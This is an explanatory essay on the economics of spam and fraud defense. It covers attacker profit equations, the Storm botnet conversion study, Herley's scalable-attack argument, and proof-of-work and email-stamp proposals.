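# Raising attackers' costs instead of closing every exploit: the economics of spam defense

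## What it means to defend by raising costs

Cost-based defense against spam, online fraud and similar large-scale abuse tries to make attacks unprofitable for most attackers. Email providers, search engines and the fraud teams of online companies all practise some version of it. They assume that some abuse will always get through, and focus on obstacles that cost an attacker more than the attack earns.

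Gmail, Google's email service, shows how a defense can let some spam through and still do its job. According to Google's page on Gmail security, *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, malware and phishing (messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money). Even if Google's own figures are right, as many as 10,000 unwanted messages a minute, or about 14 million a day, could still reach inboxes. CircleID's *Gmail Is Blocking 100 Million More Spam Messages Every Day With AI* (2019) gave the number of Gmail users as 1.5 billion, so this would be at most one message a day for every hundred users or so, which is a nuisance but leaves email usable.

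### What a filter measures

In the narrow sense, spam is unsolicited email advertising. In the wider sense, it is any message or web page that someone pushes at a mass audience for gain, whether or not the audience wants it, including pages that exist only to climb the search rankings. Scholars have not agreed on a definition, and Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) thought that the many competing ones helped explain why systematic analyses of spam were so hard to find. They studied commercial spam that is neither deceptive nor malicious, treated it as advertising, and assumed that some people want to receive it. This assumption is plausible because spam that advertises goods makes money only if somebody buys them.

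A mail provider can't directly tell whether a recipient wants a message, so it measures signals that tend to go along with the answer, such as the message's words and links, the sending computer's record and the number of people who have pressed the "spam" button. Each signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the provider wants to know. Search engines can't directly measure a page's quality either. PageRank, Google's original ranking formula, used the number of links to a page as a proxy, giving more weight to links from pages that many other pages linked to.

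Gaming means raising a proxy without raising what it stands for. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a blog post by the editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, lists several examples from email. Once filters checked for certain words, spammers misspelled them, and once filters checked for certain web addresses, spammers used many addresses that led to the same sales page. Spammers also abused the buttons that let users vote on whether a message is spam. In four months of data from Yahoo's mail service in 2009, users who had never marked a message as spam cast 63% of the "not spam" votes, which suggests that many of their accounts belonged to spammers.

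These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure tends to lose its value once people or systems optimize for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of all pages on a subject are good, and that half of the good pages have many links but only 2% of the poor pages do. A page with many links then has a 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.016), or about 86%, chance of being good. If the owners of poor pages buy links until 20% of their pages have many, that chance falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.16), or about 38%. A page with many links is now more likely to be poor than good, even though neither the good pages nor the formula has changed.

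Spammers supply the material that a filter or ranking formula measures, and they earn money when the measurement is wrong.

### Why nobody closes every exploit

A defender could try to close every exploit by finding each trick and blocking it permanently until none remain. This can work for ordinary software bugs, because the programmer knows what the program should do and can make it do that, but a spam filter has no such fixed goal.

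Attackers keep changing what they send. According to Google, 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Attackers can change this fast partly because it costs them so little to learn what works. In *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, from the late 2000s, Plice, Pavlov and Melville pointed out that spammers can find out at no cost which of their messages the filters divert and which of their servers are on a blacklist, so the defender pays for research whose results the attacker gets for free. The paper compares this to NATO letting the Warsaw Pact log in to see which of its codes NATO had broken.

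Defenders also have to limit the harm to honest users. Neil Kumaran, a Google product manager quoted by CircleID, explained that legitimate emails can share some characteristics with spam. Any rule strict enough to catch every spam message will therefore also catch a job offer from a stranger or a hospital's automatic reminder. Extra checks can burden honest users too. Google holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages for a closer look at possible phishing, so nearly everyone avoids the delay. By contrast, websites that used CAPTCHAs, distorted-text puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human, made them harder as spammers' software got better at solving them, until many legitimate users struggled too.

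A provider could close most of the exploits by refusing all mail from strangers. Plice and his co-authors regarded such steps, along with compulsory payments or deposits before delivery, as giving in to spammers, because they would end the free, anonymous and neutral email that people know. But the economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), wondered whether email that anyone can send to anyone was worth what it costs to protect, and whether people might prefer a closed circle of correspondents. Both views involve the same trade-off, because as long as strangers can write to each other, some of them will be spammers.

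### Making abuse a losing business

The alternative is to leave some exploits open but make most people who use them lose money. In ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, recounted how his research group came to think this way. By 2006 he and his colleagues had spent years working on worms, viruses and floods of hostile traffic. They had many technical successes, but the world was not getting more secure. Savage was then reading a history of the drug war and its failure to stop drugs by cutting supply. He attributed that failure to a poor understanding of how the drug trade makes money. He concluded that security researchers understood the attackers' business just as poorly, and that their technical interventions had played "minor roles, at best". He said David Aucsmith of Microsoft was the first person he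 had met who talked about the price of sending spam rather than the number of messages per day.

The clearest statement of the economic approach is *The Economics of Spam*, by the economists Rao and Reiley (2012). They warned that proposals for ending spam may go wrong by assuming that spammers will not adapt. They were lukewarm about grand schemes such as a tax or fee on every email, and preferred measures that raise the operating costs of the spam business, such as putting pressure on the relatively few financial institutions that process payments for goods sold through spam. They even considered a task force to "spam the spammers" with false responses. They did not call any of these measures a panacea, but hoped that higher costs would make many spam campaigns unprofitable.

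Several people have thought of sending false customers to spammers. Plice and his co-authors proposed creating large numbers of automated email accounts, realistic enough that spammers would waste money writing to them and sorting out their replies. Gans had suggested to Yahoo and Google that they answer each spam email they caught, perhaps by filling in the phishing forms, so that spammers could no longer find the few genuine victims among the replies. He learned that US law would apparently treat this as an attack by an American corporation, so the measure may be legally unavailable to the companies best placed to carry it out, even if it makes economic sense.

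Plice and his co-authors argued that better filters alone can increase the total amount of spam sent. Spammers compete for email users' limited attention, and new ones enter as long as there is some profit to make, until inboxes are so full that the average spammer makes none. A better filter blocks messages from all of them, so those that still get through arrive in less crowded inboxes, where recipients are more likely to notice them. Each delivered message is then worth more to its sender, and spammers send more.

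This is a prediction from models. Plice and his co-authors supported it by pointing out that spam volumes were rising while filters improved, but the rise could have had other causes. Filtering also has an opposite effect. A filter that stops 999 messages in 1,000 forces the spammer to send 1,000 to deliver one, which raises the cost of each delivered message if sending costs anything. The net result depends on which effect is larger. In the same model, the effect of raising spammers' own costs is clearer. The amount of spam settles at the point where one more campaign brings in just what it costs, so a higher cost per campaign means fewer campaigns.

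### A hundred dollars of damage for each dollar earned

Rao and Reiley also estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised for took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam therefore cost others about $100 for each $1 of revenue. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and by this ratio spam is an extreme one. The working paper that preceded the article, Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), put the ratio at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

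The figures date from around 2010 and were rough even then. By Gans's account, about $14 billion of the total is users' time, assuming that a spam message takes five seconds to deal with and an hour is worth $25. Another $6.5 billion is spending on anti-spam technology. Gans asked around and found that one second was more accurate, which would cut the cost in time to $2.8 billion and the ratio to somewhat under 50 to 1. The published summary also compares American costs with worldwide revenue, but in a passage from the article reprinted in the New Statesman, the $20 billion is the worldwide total. The working paper's ratio is $100 lost per dollar of profit, while the published article uses revenue. None of these corrections would bring the ratio close to 1 to 1, and the argument requires only that it was large.

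The spam industry takes in an estimated $200 million a year, and it cannot keep spending more than that to get around its opponents. But defenders were already spending about thirty times that much on technology, and the spammers were still in business, so outspending the attacker is evidently not enough. The money has to be spent where it raises the attacker's costs.

### Four premises

Cost-based defense rests on four premises: attackers seek profit, they have limited budgets, they have alternatives, and the abuse that continues despite the defense is tolerable. Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

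The prospect of losing money deters only attackers who are seeking profit. Savage's group became convinced that profit drives much of online crime when they saw how broad the underground trade in hijacked accounts, credit cards, mailing tools and address lists was. Someone who sends messages to harass a former partner or disrupt an election may stop for some other reason, or not at all.

Raising costs deters attackers because their budgets are limited. An attacker with unlimited funds could simply pay. Budgets include time and effort as well as money. The difficulty of writing long limited the number of submissions to magazines and letters to newspapers, but generative AI has removed that limit, as Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026) notes. Budgets also differ between attackers. *Beyond Optimization by Proxy*, a blog post about the manipulation of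 search rankings, argues that a more complicated ranking formula drives out amateurs and so makes manipulation more lucrative for serious operators, who can use networks of hijacked computers and hacked websites. Its author expected such improvements to work for a while but not to solve the problem permanently. Plice and his co-authors similarly said of filters that attackers who survive them face less competition.

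An attacker gives up sooner when he has something better to do. Gans described spammers as talented criminal entrepreneurs and suggested discouraging them by reversing the usual advice on promoting entrepreneurship. Countermeasures would make spamming more costly, while attractive honest work would give spammers a better use for their talent. He guessed, without giving data, that the boom in mobile apps might already have drawn some of them away. The better alternative may also be another crime, or the same crime against someone with weaker defenses, in which case the defender gains but society may not.

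The premise that some residual abuse is acceptable depends on how much the victims lose. A spam message that slips through usually takes its reader a few seconds to deal with, and a provider can add up millions of such losses and decide that the total is acceptable. Plice and his co-authors acknowledged that their plan would not eliminate spam. Gans described the $8 billion to $20 billion a year needed to keep email going as the price of having it. This reasoning works when losses are small and numerous enough for an average to be meaningful, but it would not work for an attack that could do irreparable damage by succeeding once.

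In arguments about AI, some people cite spam defense as a case where a proxy has stayed useful under constant attack because its owners keep correcting it. An AI system that learns by pursuing a score is also pursuing a proxy, and they hope steady correction could keep that score meaningful too.

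## The attacker's profit equation

A spam campaign makes money if its sales bring in more than its messages and equipment cost. Let N be the number of messages the spammer sends, d the share that get delivered, r the conversion rate per delivered message, m the spammer's margin on each sale, c the cost of sending one message, and F the fixed costs, such as software and web hosting, which stay the same however many messages go out. Then:

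profit = N × d × r × m − N × c − F

In a hypothetical campaign, a spammer sends 10 million messages at $30 per million, for a total of $300. If 20% get through, 2 million people receive one. If one in 200,000 of them buys and the spammer earns $50 per sale, the ten sales bring in $500. Subtracting the sending costs leaves $200 towards the fixed costs.

Setting the profit to zero gives the break-even conversion rate:

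r = (c + F/N) / (d × m)

In a large campaign F/N is tiny, so the break-even rate is close to c / (d × m). In the example this is one sale per 333,000 delivered messages. Researchers often know how many messages a spammer sent but not how many arrived, so they count sales per message sent. The break-even rate is then c / m, or one sale per 1.67 million messages in the example. The two rates differ by a factor of five here, and confusing them can make a losing campaign look profitable.

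Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Spamalytics* that, because sending costs are tiny, the most profitable strategy is probably to send as much spam as possible. In the equation, a spammer who makes any profit on the average message earns more by sending more, while one who loses even a little does best to send none. A small extra cost per message can therefore matter a lot, although real campaigns change more gradually because the best addresses run out.

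### Inside the Storm botnet

Spammers' prices and commissions are fairly easy to find out, but the conversion rate is harder to measure because it depends on what millions of strangers do with their email. Kanich, Savage and colleagues concluded that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer", and they found a way to do this without sending any spam of their own.

Storm was a botnet that spread by emailing people links to its malware. A few master servers held the instructions, thousands of worker machines sent the spam, and proxy machines passed instructions to the workers and reports back to the servers. Storm made a newly infected machine a proxy if other computers on the internet could reach it. The researchers infected eight of their own machines in a controlled environment so they would become proxies, then waited for workers to connect.

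When a worker requested work, a master server sent it a message template, a list of addresses, and lists of words and links to fill in the template. The researchers' proxies replaced the links before they reached the worker, so the spam led to websites the researchers ran. One site was a near-exact copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but anyone who clicked "Checkout" got an error page. The researchers counted each such click as a sale, although they couldn't know whether the visitor would have paid.

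They also had to separate customers from software. Security companies and other researchers run programs that open the links in spam, and these programs made about 87% of the requests to the pharmacy site. The researchers put a different identifier in each message's link, then discarded visitors who used several identifiers, loaded neither images nor scripts, or otherwise behaved like a program. No program reached the checkout, so mistakes in this sorting can't have changed the number of sales.

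The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008. Two other campaigns tried to infect new machines with malware disguised as software for viewing an electronic postcard. The researchers replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
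| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits by people | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages sent per sale or infection | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

Kanich and colleagues give slightly different message totals for the two infection campaigns elsewhere in the paper, but the pharmacy figures are consistent throughout. The 28 pharmacy sales, all but one for male-enhancement products, would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $98 each.

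Later summaries give different numbers. Conversable Economist, quoting Rao and Reiley's article, reports 345 million messages, three-quarters of them stopped by blacklists, and one sale per 3 million. Kanich and colleagues attribute the undelivered three-quarters to several causes, including addresses that did not exist. The rate of one sale per 3 million counts only messages that a mail server accepted. The rate for all messages sent was one per 12.4 million, which CCIED's *Spamalytics* project page rounds to 12.5 million. The blog post cites one sale per 3 million as evidence that spam is profitable, but whether it is depends on what the messages cost.

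### Why a renter would have lost money

Pharmacy affiliate programs paid spammers commissions of around 40% to 50%, so the spammer's share of a $98 sale would have been $39 to $49. If we round this up to $50, the spammer would have earned $1,400 from the whole campaign, or about $4 per million messages.

According to Kanich and colleagues, hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost a little under $80 per million messages. At that price, the campaign would have cost nearly $28,000. If a spammer could instead have rented a botnet for $33 per million messages, he would have needed one sale per 1.5 million messages to break even, or about 229 sales. With the campaign's 28 sales, he would have lost about $10,000.

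An unlucky month does not explain this result, because a campaign that should bring in 229 sales would almost never bring in as few as 28 if the buyers acted independently. Repeat orders could have changed the conclusion, as the researchers noted, but each of the 28 buyers would have had to order about eight times to cover a rent of $33 per million emails.

The result may not hold for other products. Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against using their rates in other contexts. They cited a newspaper's account of a spammer who sold a herbal stimulant in the early 2000s and made 36 sales per 100,000 messages, about 4,500 times Storm's rate. Almost anyone could have made money at that rate. But Storm's income does not look unusually low for its time. Its sales came to $7.86 per million messages before the affiliate program took its share. Rao and Reiley's estimate of $200 million a year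 for the whole industry comes to about $5.50 per million, using Conversable Economist's figure of 100 billion spam messages a day. The two results are not fully independent, since Rao and Reiley based their estimate on studies of this kind.

Rao and Reiley also compared the break-even rates of spam and other kinds of advertising. The following table makes a similar comparison, assuming a profit margin of $50 per sale. Kanich and colleagues quote the costs of postal mail and hired spam, and the other costs are assumptions.

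| Channel | Cost per thousand contacts | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Post | $250 to $1,000 | one sale per 50 to 200 letters |
| Telemarketing, at $1 a call | $1,000 | one per 50 calls |
| Online display advertising | $2 | one per 25,000 views |
| Spam, hired at $80 per million | $0.08 | one per 625,000 messages |
| Spam, rented botnet at $33 per million | $0.033 | one per 1.5 million messages |

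A company that sends letters has to choose its recipients carefully, because it loses money if fewer than one in 50 to 200 of them buys. A spammer can email more than a million people for each customer without losing money. Storm's pharmacy campaign emailed about eight times as many people per customer as this limit allows.

### Who could still profit

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, which suggests someone was making money from it. One explanation, according to Kanich and colleagues, is that Storm's owners sent the spam themselves and so paid no rent for the botnet. The pharmacy messages went to almost the same mix of email domains as the messages that spread Storm's malware, which only the owners had reason to send. Both kinds of message also went to addresses Storm had copied from the hard drives of infected machines. Storm's smaller campaigns showed neither pattern, so they may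 have been sent for paying customers.

The price of infected machines supports the same conclusion. Storm's postcard and April Fool campaigns needed 265,000 and 178,000 messages respectively to infect one machine. At $80 per million messages, hiring someone to send the spam would have cost $21 and $14 per machine. Yet criminals could buy infected machines in developed countries for 10 to 18 cents each, according to Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. The prices come from different years, but the gap is so large that spreading Storm by email made sense only for someone who could send messages almost for free.

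The researchers estimated that their proxies had handled about 1.5% of Storm. From that, they put the pharmacy campaign's sales at about $7,000 a day, and at $3.5 million a year if Storm sent every day at the rate of its active days. The affiliate program would probably have taken half, leaving the owners $1.75 million to cover the cost of building and running the botnet. Kanich and colleagues guessed that this cost was roughly that of two or three good programmers. The owners' estimated share is far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM employee had claimed for Storm, but it is of the same order as the $2.7 million that, according to Herley, the owners of a botnet behind a third of the world's spam apparently earned in 2010.

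Kanich and colleagues concluded that spammers' profit margins may be thin enough for new defenses to hurt them. But $1.75 million is a lot more than a few programmers cost, so Storm's owners could have hired several more and still made money. Their income was thin only per message. At $4 per million, a message earned four ten-thousandths of a cent, and any defense that added that much to the cost of sending each one would have made the campaign unprofitable, however large the botnet.

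An owner who uses his own botnet also gives up the money he could make by hiring it out. If he can find a customer who pays $33 per million messages, he earns more than the $4 he would make by advertising pills. Storm's owners probably did not have enough such customers, and Kanich and colleagues inferred that the market for hired spam was still too small or inefficient to bring prices down. This matters to defenders because a larger, cheaper rental market would let people run spam campaigns without first building a botnet.

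### How a filter works like a price

When a filter goes from blocking 98% of spam to blocking 99%, the spammer has to send 100 messages instead of 50 to deliver one, so the cost of each delivered message (c / d in the equation) doubles. Going from no filter to one that blocks half of all spam also doubles that cost, so the last few percentage points blocked matter most to the attacker.

But doubling a cost matters little when sending is almost free, and a spammer with spare capacity can respond to a better filter by sending more. Kanich and colleagues noted that earlier filters had led spammers to do this, and cited an estimate of more than 120 billion spam messages a day in 2008. Filters and sending costs therefore work best together. A new cost of $10 per million messages sent adds a thousandth of a cent to each delivered message without a filter, and a tenth of a cent with a filter that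 blocks 99%.

To measure how filters affected Storm's messages, the researchers added their own test accounts to the workers' address lists. About one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through one in 760. A spammer who paid $80 per million messages would have spent about $1.17 for each one that reached a Gmail inbox, more than it costs to mail a letter. These results come from one campaign over a few weeks, and Kanich and colleagues did not think they should be used to rank the providers.

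Most of Storm's visitors probably used mail services with weaker filters than Gmail's, or found the messages in their spam folders. If every mailbox had been as well protected as the Gmail accounts, only about 24,000 of the 347.6 million messages would have reached an inbox, and nearly half the people who got one would have had to visit the site, which is much less likely. The researchers saw many small email domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Storm sent few messages to each, but together they had a significant number of users. A spammer who already earns almost nothing at Gmail would lose little if its filter improved, so reducing his income would take better filters at the small domains.

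Blacklists similarly reduce how much of a machine's spam gets delivered. Many mail servers refuse messages from any internet address on a shared list of known spam senders. Kanich and colleagues downloaded one such list every half hour for almost two weeks and found that it contained 81% of the Storm workers that had sent delivery reports. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, typically more than four days before, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half of receiving orders. After a worker's address was listed, most domains accepted a smaller share of its messages, though some did not.

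Blacklists thus reduce what each of a spammer's machines can earn. A machine that costs 10 to 18 cents has to send 25,000 to 45,000 pharmacy messages, at $4 in revenue per million, to recover its price. Workers sent an average of 11,000 each while connected to the researchers' proxies, often in a single short session, so a few such sessions could be enough. If a blacklist halves the deliveries, the spammer has to send twice as many messages. Blacklisting did hurt Storm, but evidently not enough to put it out of business, since the $4 already reflects the blacklisting of its machines at the time.

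### Which attackers give up first

Spammers differ in skill and cost. Skilled spammers earn more per message because they write better advertisements or have better addresses. Spammers who own a botnet pay less to send. The next table gives invented figures for four spammers, in dollars per million messages, and shows two ways to reduce their profits.

| Spammer | Income | Cost | Profit | Profit if sending costs $4 more | Profit if a filter halves deliveries |
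|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled owner | 12 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| Ordinary owner | 4 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Skilled renter | 40 | 33 | 7 | 3 | −13 |
| Ordinary renter | 35 | 33 | 2 | −2 | −15.50 |

The ordinary renter has the smallest profit, so either an extra cost per message or a better filter drives him out first. An extra cost per message then removes the ordinary owner, who makes less profit per message than the skilled renter, while the skilled renter stays. A better filter cuts everyone's income by the same share, which hurts spammers more if they spend a larger share of their income on sending. It therefore removes the skilled renter next, while the ordinary owner stays.

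The skilled owner survives both. If he sends most of the spam, a defense can drive out three in four spammers while users see little improvement. He may even gain because, as Plice and his co-authors explained, the attackers who remain have less competition. Counting the attackers who give up is therefore a poor way to judge a cost-based defense, and measuring the abuse that gets through is better.

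### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

Spam costs almost nothing per recipient because the spammer puts no effort into any particular one. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on one of Herley's talks, notes that once a phisher has his equipment in place, the difference in cost between sending 5 million and 10 million emails is negligible. Herley distinguishes scalable attacks from non-scalable or targeted ones, such as guessing someone's password from facts about his life, which require work on each victim and so cost more in proportion to the number of victims.

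Suppose a targeted attack takes a day's work worth $100. At the hired rate, Storm's 347.6 million messages would have cost $28,000, which would pay for 280 targeted attacks. To break even, each attack has to earn $100 on average, while each spam message needs to earn less than a hundredth of a cent. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that a targeted attacker must go after people who are worth much more than average. This works only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can tell who they are. A company's finance director meets both conditions, but most people with an email account do not.

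A scalable attack that reaches millions of people cannot go unnoticed, so when it succeeds, it alerts defenders and attracts imitators who compete for the same victims. According to Herley, scalable attacks are also a minority of all possible attacks, because any attack that needs physical presence, research or conversation does not scale.

### Why so many weaknesses go unused

Herley pointed out that 2 billion internet users cannot all face an attacker who will find and use the weakest point in their defenses. Even 2 million attackers would each have a thousand users to deal with, and most people neglect basic precautions without coming to regular harm. Security experts often assume such an attacker, which is sensible for one person facing one determined enemy.

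Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that someone who attacks a crowd has to make a profit on the crowd as a whole. Some people use their dog's name as a password, and an attacker who knows the name can sometimes get into their bank account. But finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the attacker could steal with them. If each name took ten minutes of work at $10 an hour, the total would be $1.67 million. If one name in a thousand then opened an account from which he could take $500, he would collect only $500,000. A jealous acquaintance who already knows the dog's name can still exploit the weakness at no cost.

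The attacker could do better if he knew in advance whose accounts were worth attacking, but profitable victims are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover his costs. Herley calculated that he would need a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, a mammogram is positive about 14 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't, and doctors have had decades of data to improve it. The attacker can learn what profitable victims look like only by first finding many of them.

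Signs that identify profitable victims well when they are common also become much less reliable when they are rare. Suppose that when one person in 100 is profitable, 90% of the people who show a certain sign are profitable. If only one in 100,000 is profitable, that share falls to about 0.9%. Herley gives 0.09% because he used an approximation that fails for probabilities as high as 90%, but the corrected figure still supports his point. The attacker can attack only the few people who show the strongest signs, but he then misses most of the profitable ones.

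A thief who breaks into a bank account may still earn nothing. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used only once or twice before the bank notices. Herley argued that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits this kind of theft, which would explain why stolen bank logins reportedly sold for less than a cent per dollar in the account. If he is right, making mules harder to recruit may prevent more theft than protecting a few more passwords.

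## Charging for each message

The most direct way to change a spammer's profit equation is to raise c, the cost of sending one message. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have made Storm's pharmacy campaign unprofitable, while someone who sends 50 emails a day would pay only about 18 cents a year. Inventors have proposed requiring senders to spend computing time, pay a fee, or put down a deposit that the recipient may keep.

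### Paying with computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer must compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function before a recipient accepts its message, an approach now called proof of work. A computer that sends a few dozen emails a day can easily do this work in its idle time, but one that sends 50,000 has less than two seconds for each.

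Lecture slides from the University of San Francisco (2017) list what Dwork and Naor required of such a function. Computing it must take a moderate amount of work, checking the answer must be easy, and computing a thousand answers must take about a thousand times as much work as computing one. One of their candidates was finding square roots modulo a prime. Suppose the prime is 23 and the message produces the number 13. The sender must find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The number 6 works, because 36 is 23 plus 13. The recipient can check this with one multiplication. With a prime 1,000 binary digits long, the check still takes one multiplication, but finding the root takes about a thousand.

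Adam Back came up with the same idea independently in 1997. His system, which Back (2002) describes in *Hashcash*, uses a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a fixed-length string of binary digits that nobody can predict without computing it. It works as follows:

1. The sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the time and a random starting value.
2. It adds a number to the line and computes the hash.
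3. If the hash doesn't begin with the required number of zeros, it changes the number and tries again.
4. When it succeeds, it attaches the line to the email as a stamp.
5. The recipient's computer hashes the line once, counts the zeros, and checks the address, the time and a list of stamps it has already accepted.

Each try has a one in 2^k chance of producing k zeros, so a stamp takes 2^k tries on average. A computer that makes a million tries a second needs about one second for 20 zeros and 34 seconds for 25. The time varies randomly, and about one stamp in 20 takes more than three times the average. Since each stamp names its recipient, a spammer who writes to a million people needs a million stamps. The recipient can delete stamps from the list once they expire.

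### How hard the puzzle has to be

Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how much work per email would stop spam. They began with a spammer who bought his own computers. Each cost about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection, and he wanted to earn another $1 a day from it for his labour. Spammers at the time could charge advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, so he needed to send 40,000 a day from each machine. A 2.2-second puzzle for each email would stop him from sending more than that.

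But if spam became scarcer, its price could rise. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email. Laurie and Clayton estimated that about one recipient in 33,000 bought something, so at that price an advertiser would pay $33 per sale. Some advertisers could afford this. One fake medicine, for example, cost $2.50 to make and sold for $59.95. At 0.1 cents each, 2,000 emails would bring in the $2 a day the spammer wanted, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit the spammer to that number.

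A spammer with a botnet doesn't pay for the computers or the electricity. For this case, Laurie and Clayton asked how long a computer would have to work on a puzzle for each message to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email. People sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so spammers would have to be limited to 250 million. If they controlled a million machines, each machine could send 250 messages a day, and each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

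These limits would apply to honest senders too. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton assumed would be exempt. They examined one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider to see how much people differed from this average.

| | Spammer buys computers | Spammer has a million hijacked machines |
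|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 emails | 250 emails |
| Work per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with the honest average | 33 times, or 8 if spammers' computers are faster | 4 times |
| Honest senders over the limit in a day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders over the limit in an hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people switch on their computers just before they write. The adjustment for faster computers is generous. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a good PC could take an hour on a handheld device. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor's *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (2003) describes puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less between computers than processor speed. Even with these puzzles, a cheap set-top box took about four times as long as a fast workstation.

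Storm's results, published four years later, suggest that Laurie and Clayton overestimated what spam could earn. Storm needed 12.4 million messages per sale, compared with their figure of 33,000. At Storm's income of $4 per million messages, a spammer using a computer that costs $1 a day would have to send 250,000 messages a day to break even, and a puzzle that took about a third of a second would prevent that. But a hijacked machine is so cheap that 25,000 to 45,000 messages cover its price. If the spammer can use it around the clock for a month, the puzzle has to take about one to one and three-quarter minutes to make the machine unprofitable. That is about 170 to 300 times as long as the puzzle needed for the $1-a-day computer. Even this may be too little, because each message would probably earn more if there were less spam.

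### Charging suspicious senders more

Back objected that the calculation ignored systems that require proof of work only for a first message to someone new. In *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) replied that this might well change the result but would add many complications, and that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof of work by itself. Later researchers accepted that a uniform work requirement fails and tried to vary it.

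Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, made the computational work required for each email depend on the sender's reputation. A sender in good standing does 10 seconds of work per email. If a filter identifies one of his messages as spam, he must do 350 seconds of work for each of the next 14. New senders also start at 350 seconds, because more than 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious, according to CipherTrust, an anti-spam company. In a simulation where the filter caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest mail, spammers averaged 349 seconds per message and honest senders averaged 52.

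Those 52 seconds are just over the 50-second limit that Liu and Camp set for honest users, which they took from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper. The time also varies widely between emails. An honest sender must do the longer computation whenever the filter has wrongly flagged any of his last 14 messages, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13%. Most of his emails therefore take 10 seconds, but about one in eight takes nearly six minutes. The simulated average also seems to leave out the longer computation required of newcomers. Someone who does it for the first 14 of his first 100 emails would average about 96 seconds per email over those 100.

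The scheme works even if the filter misses a lot of spam. If the filter catches only 30%, the chance that it misses 14 spam messages in a row is 0.7%, so a spammer almost always pays the high price. Wrongly flagging honest mail does more damage, because each mistake affects 14 messages.

Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical POW Exchange* (2007) proposed a scheme that doesn't use reputations. The recipient's server would read each message and require about an hour of computation only if its filter flagged the message as suspected spam. With a filter that is right 99.9% of the time, honest senders would do an average of 3.6 seconds of work per message, while a spammer's machine could deliver only 24 suspected messages a day. Ten million hijacked machines could deliver 240 million a day, but Gardner-Stephen gives a tenth of that total because of an arithmetic error.

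But a spammer doesn't have to do the work. He can abandon every message that the filter suspects and keep sending, since one in a thousand gets through without a puzzle. A machine that tries 24,000 messages a day would deliver 24 this way, as many as if it had spent the whole day on puzzles. Gardner-Stephen suggested temporarily blocking machines that repeatedly refuse to do the work. That would help, but the block would then limit the spammer, rather than the puzzles. The proposal is more useful to honest senders. When a filter wrongly rejects their mail, they can spend an hour of computing time to get it delivered, so the recipient can use a stricter filter.

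Few email providers adopted these schemes. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), pointed out that the models assume everyone adopts proof of work at once. If only one provider required it, that provider would reject or delay mail from everyone whose software had not changed.

### Stamps and deposits

A stamp bought with money would avoid the problem of unequal computers, but it would also charge for wanted mail. In slides from a talk, Laurie and Clayton estimated that one-cent stamps on 25 billion legitimate emails a day would cost $91 billion a year. Soysa, Buyya and Nath argued in *GridEmail* (2003) that people pay for messages that benefit themselves, so a price also discourages messages that mainly help the recipient. For example, a stranger who notices a mistake on someone's website may not pay to report it.

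Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash proposed a refundable deposit called an attention bond. When a stranger writes to someone, the recipient's mail system asks the stranger to place a small sum with a third party before it delivers the message. After reading the message, the recipient can keep the money or let it go back to the sender. People on the recipient's list of approved contacts don't have to post a bond.

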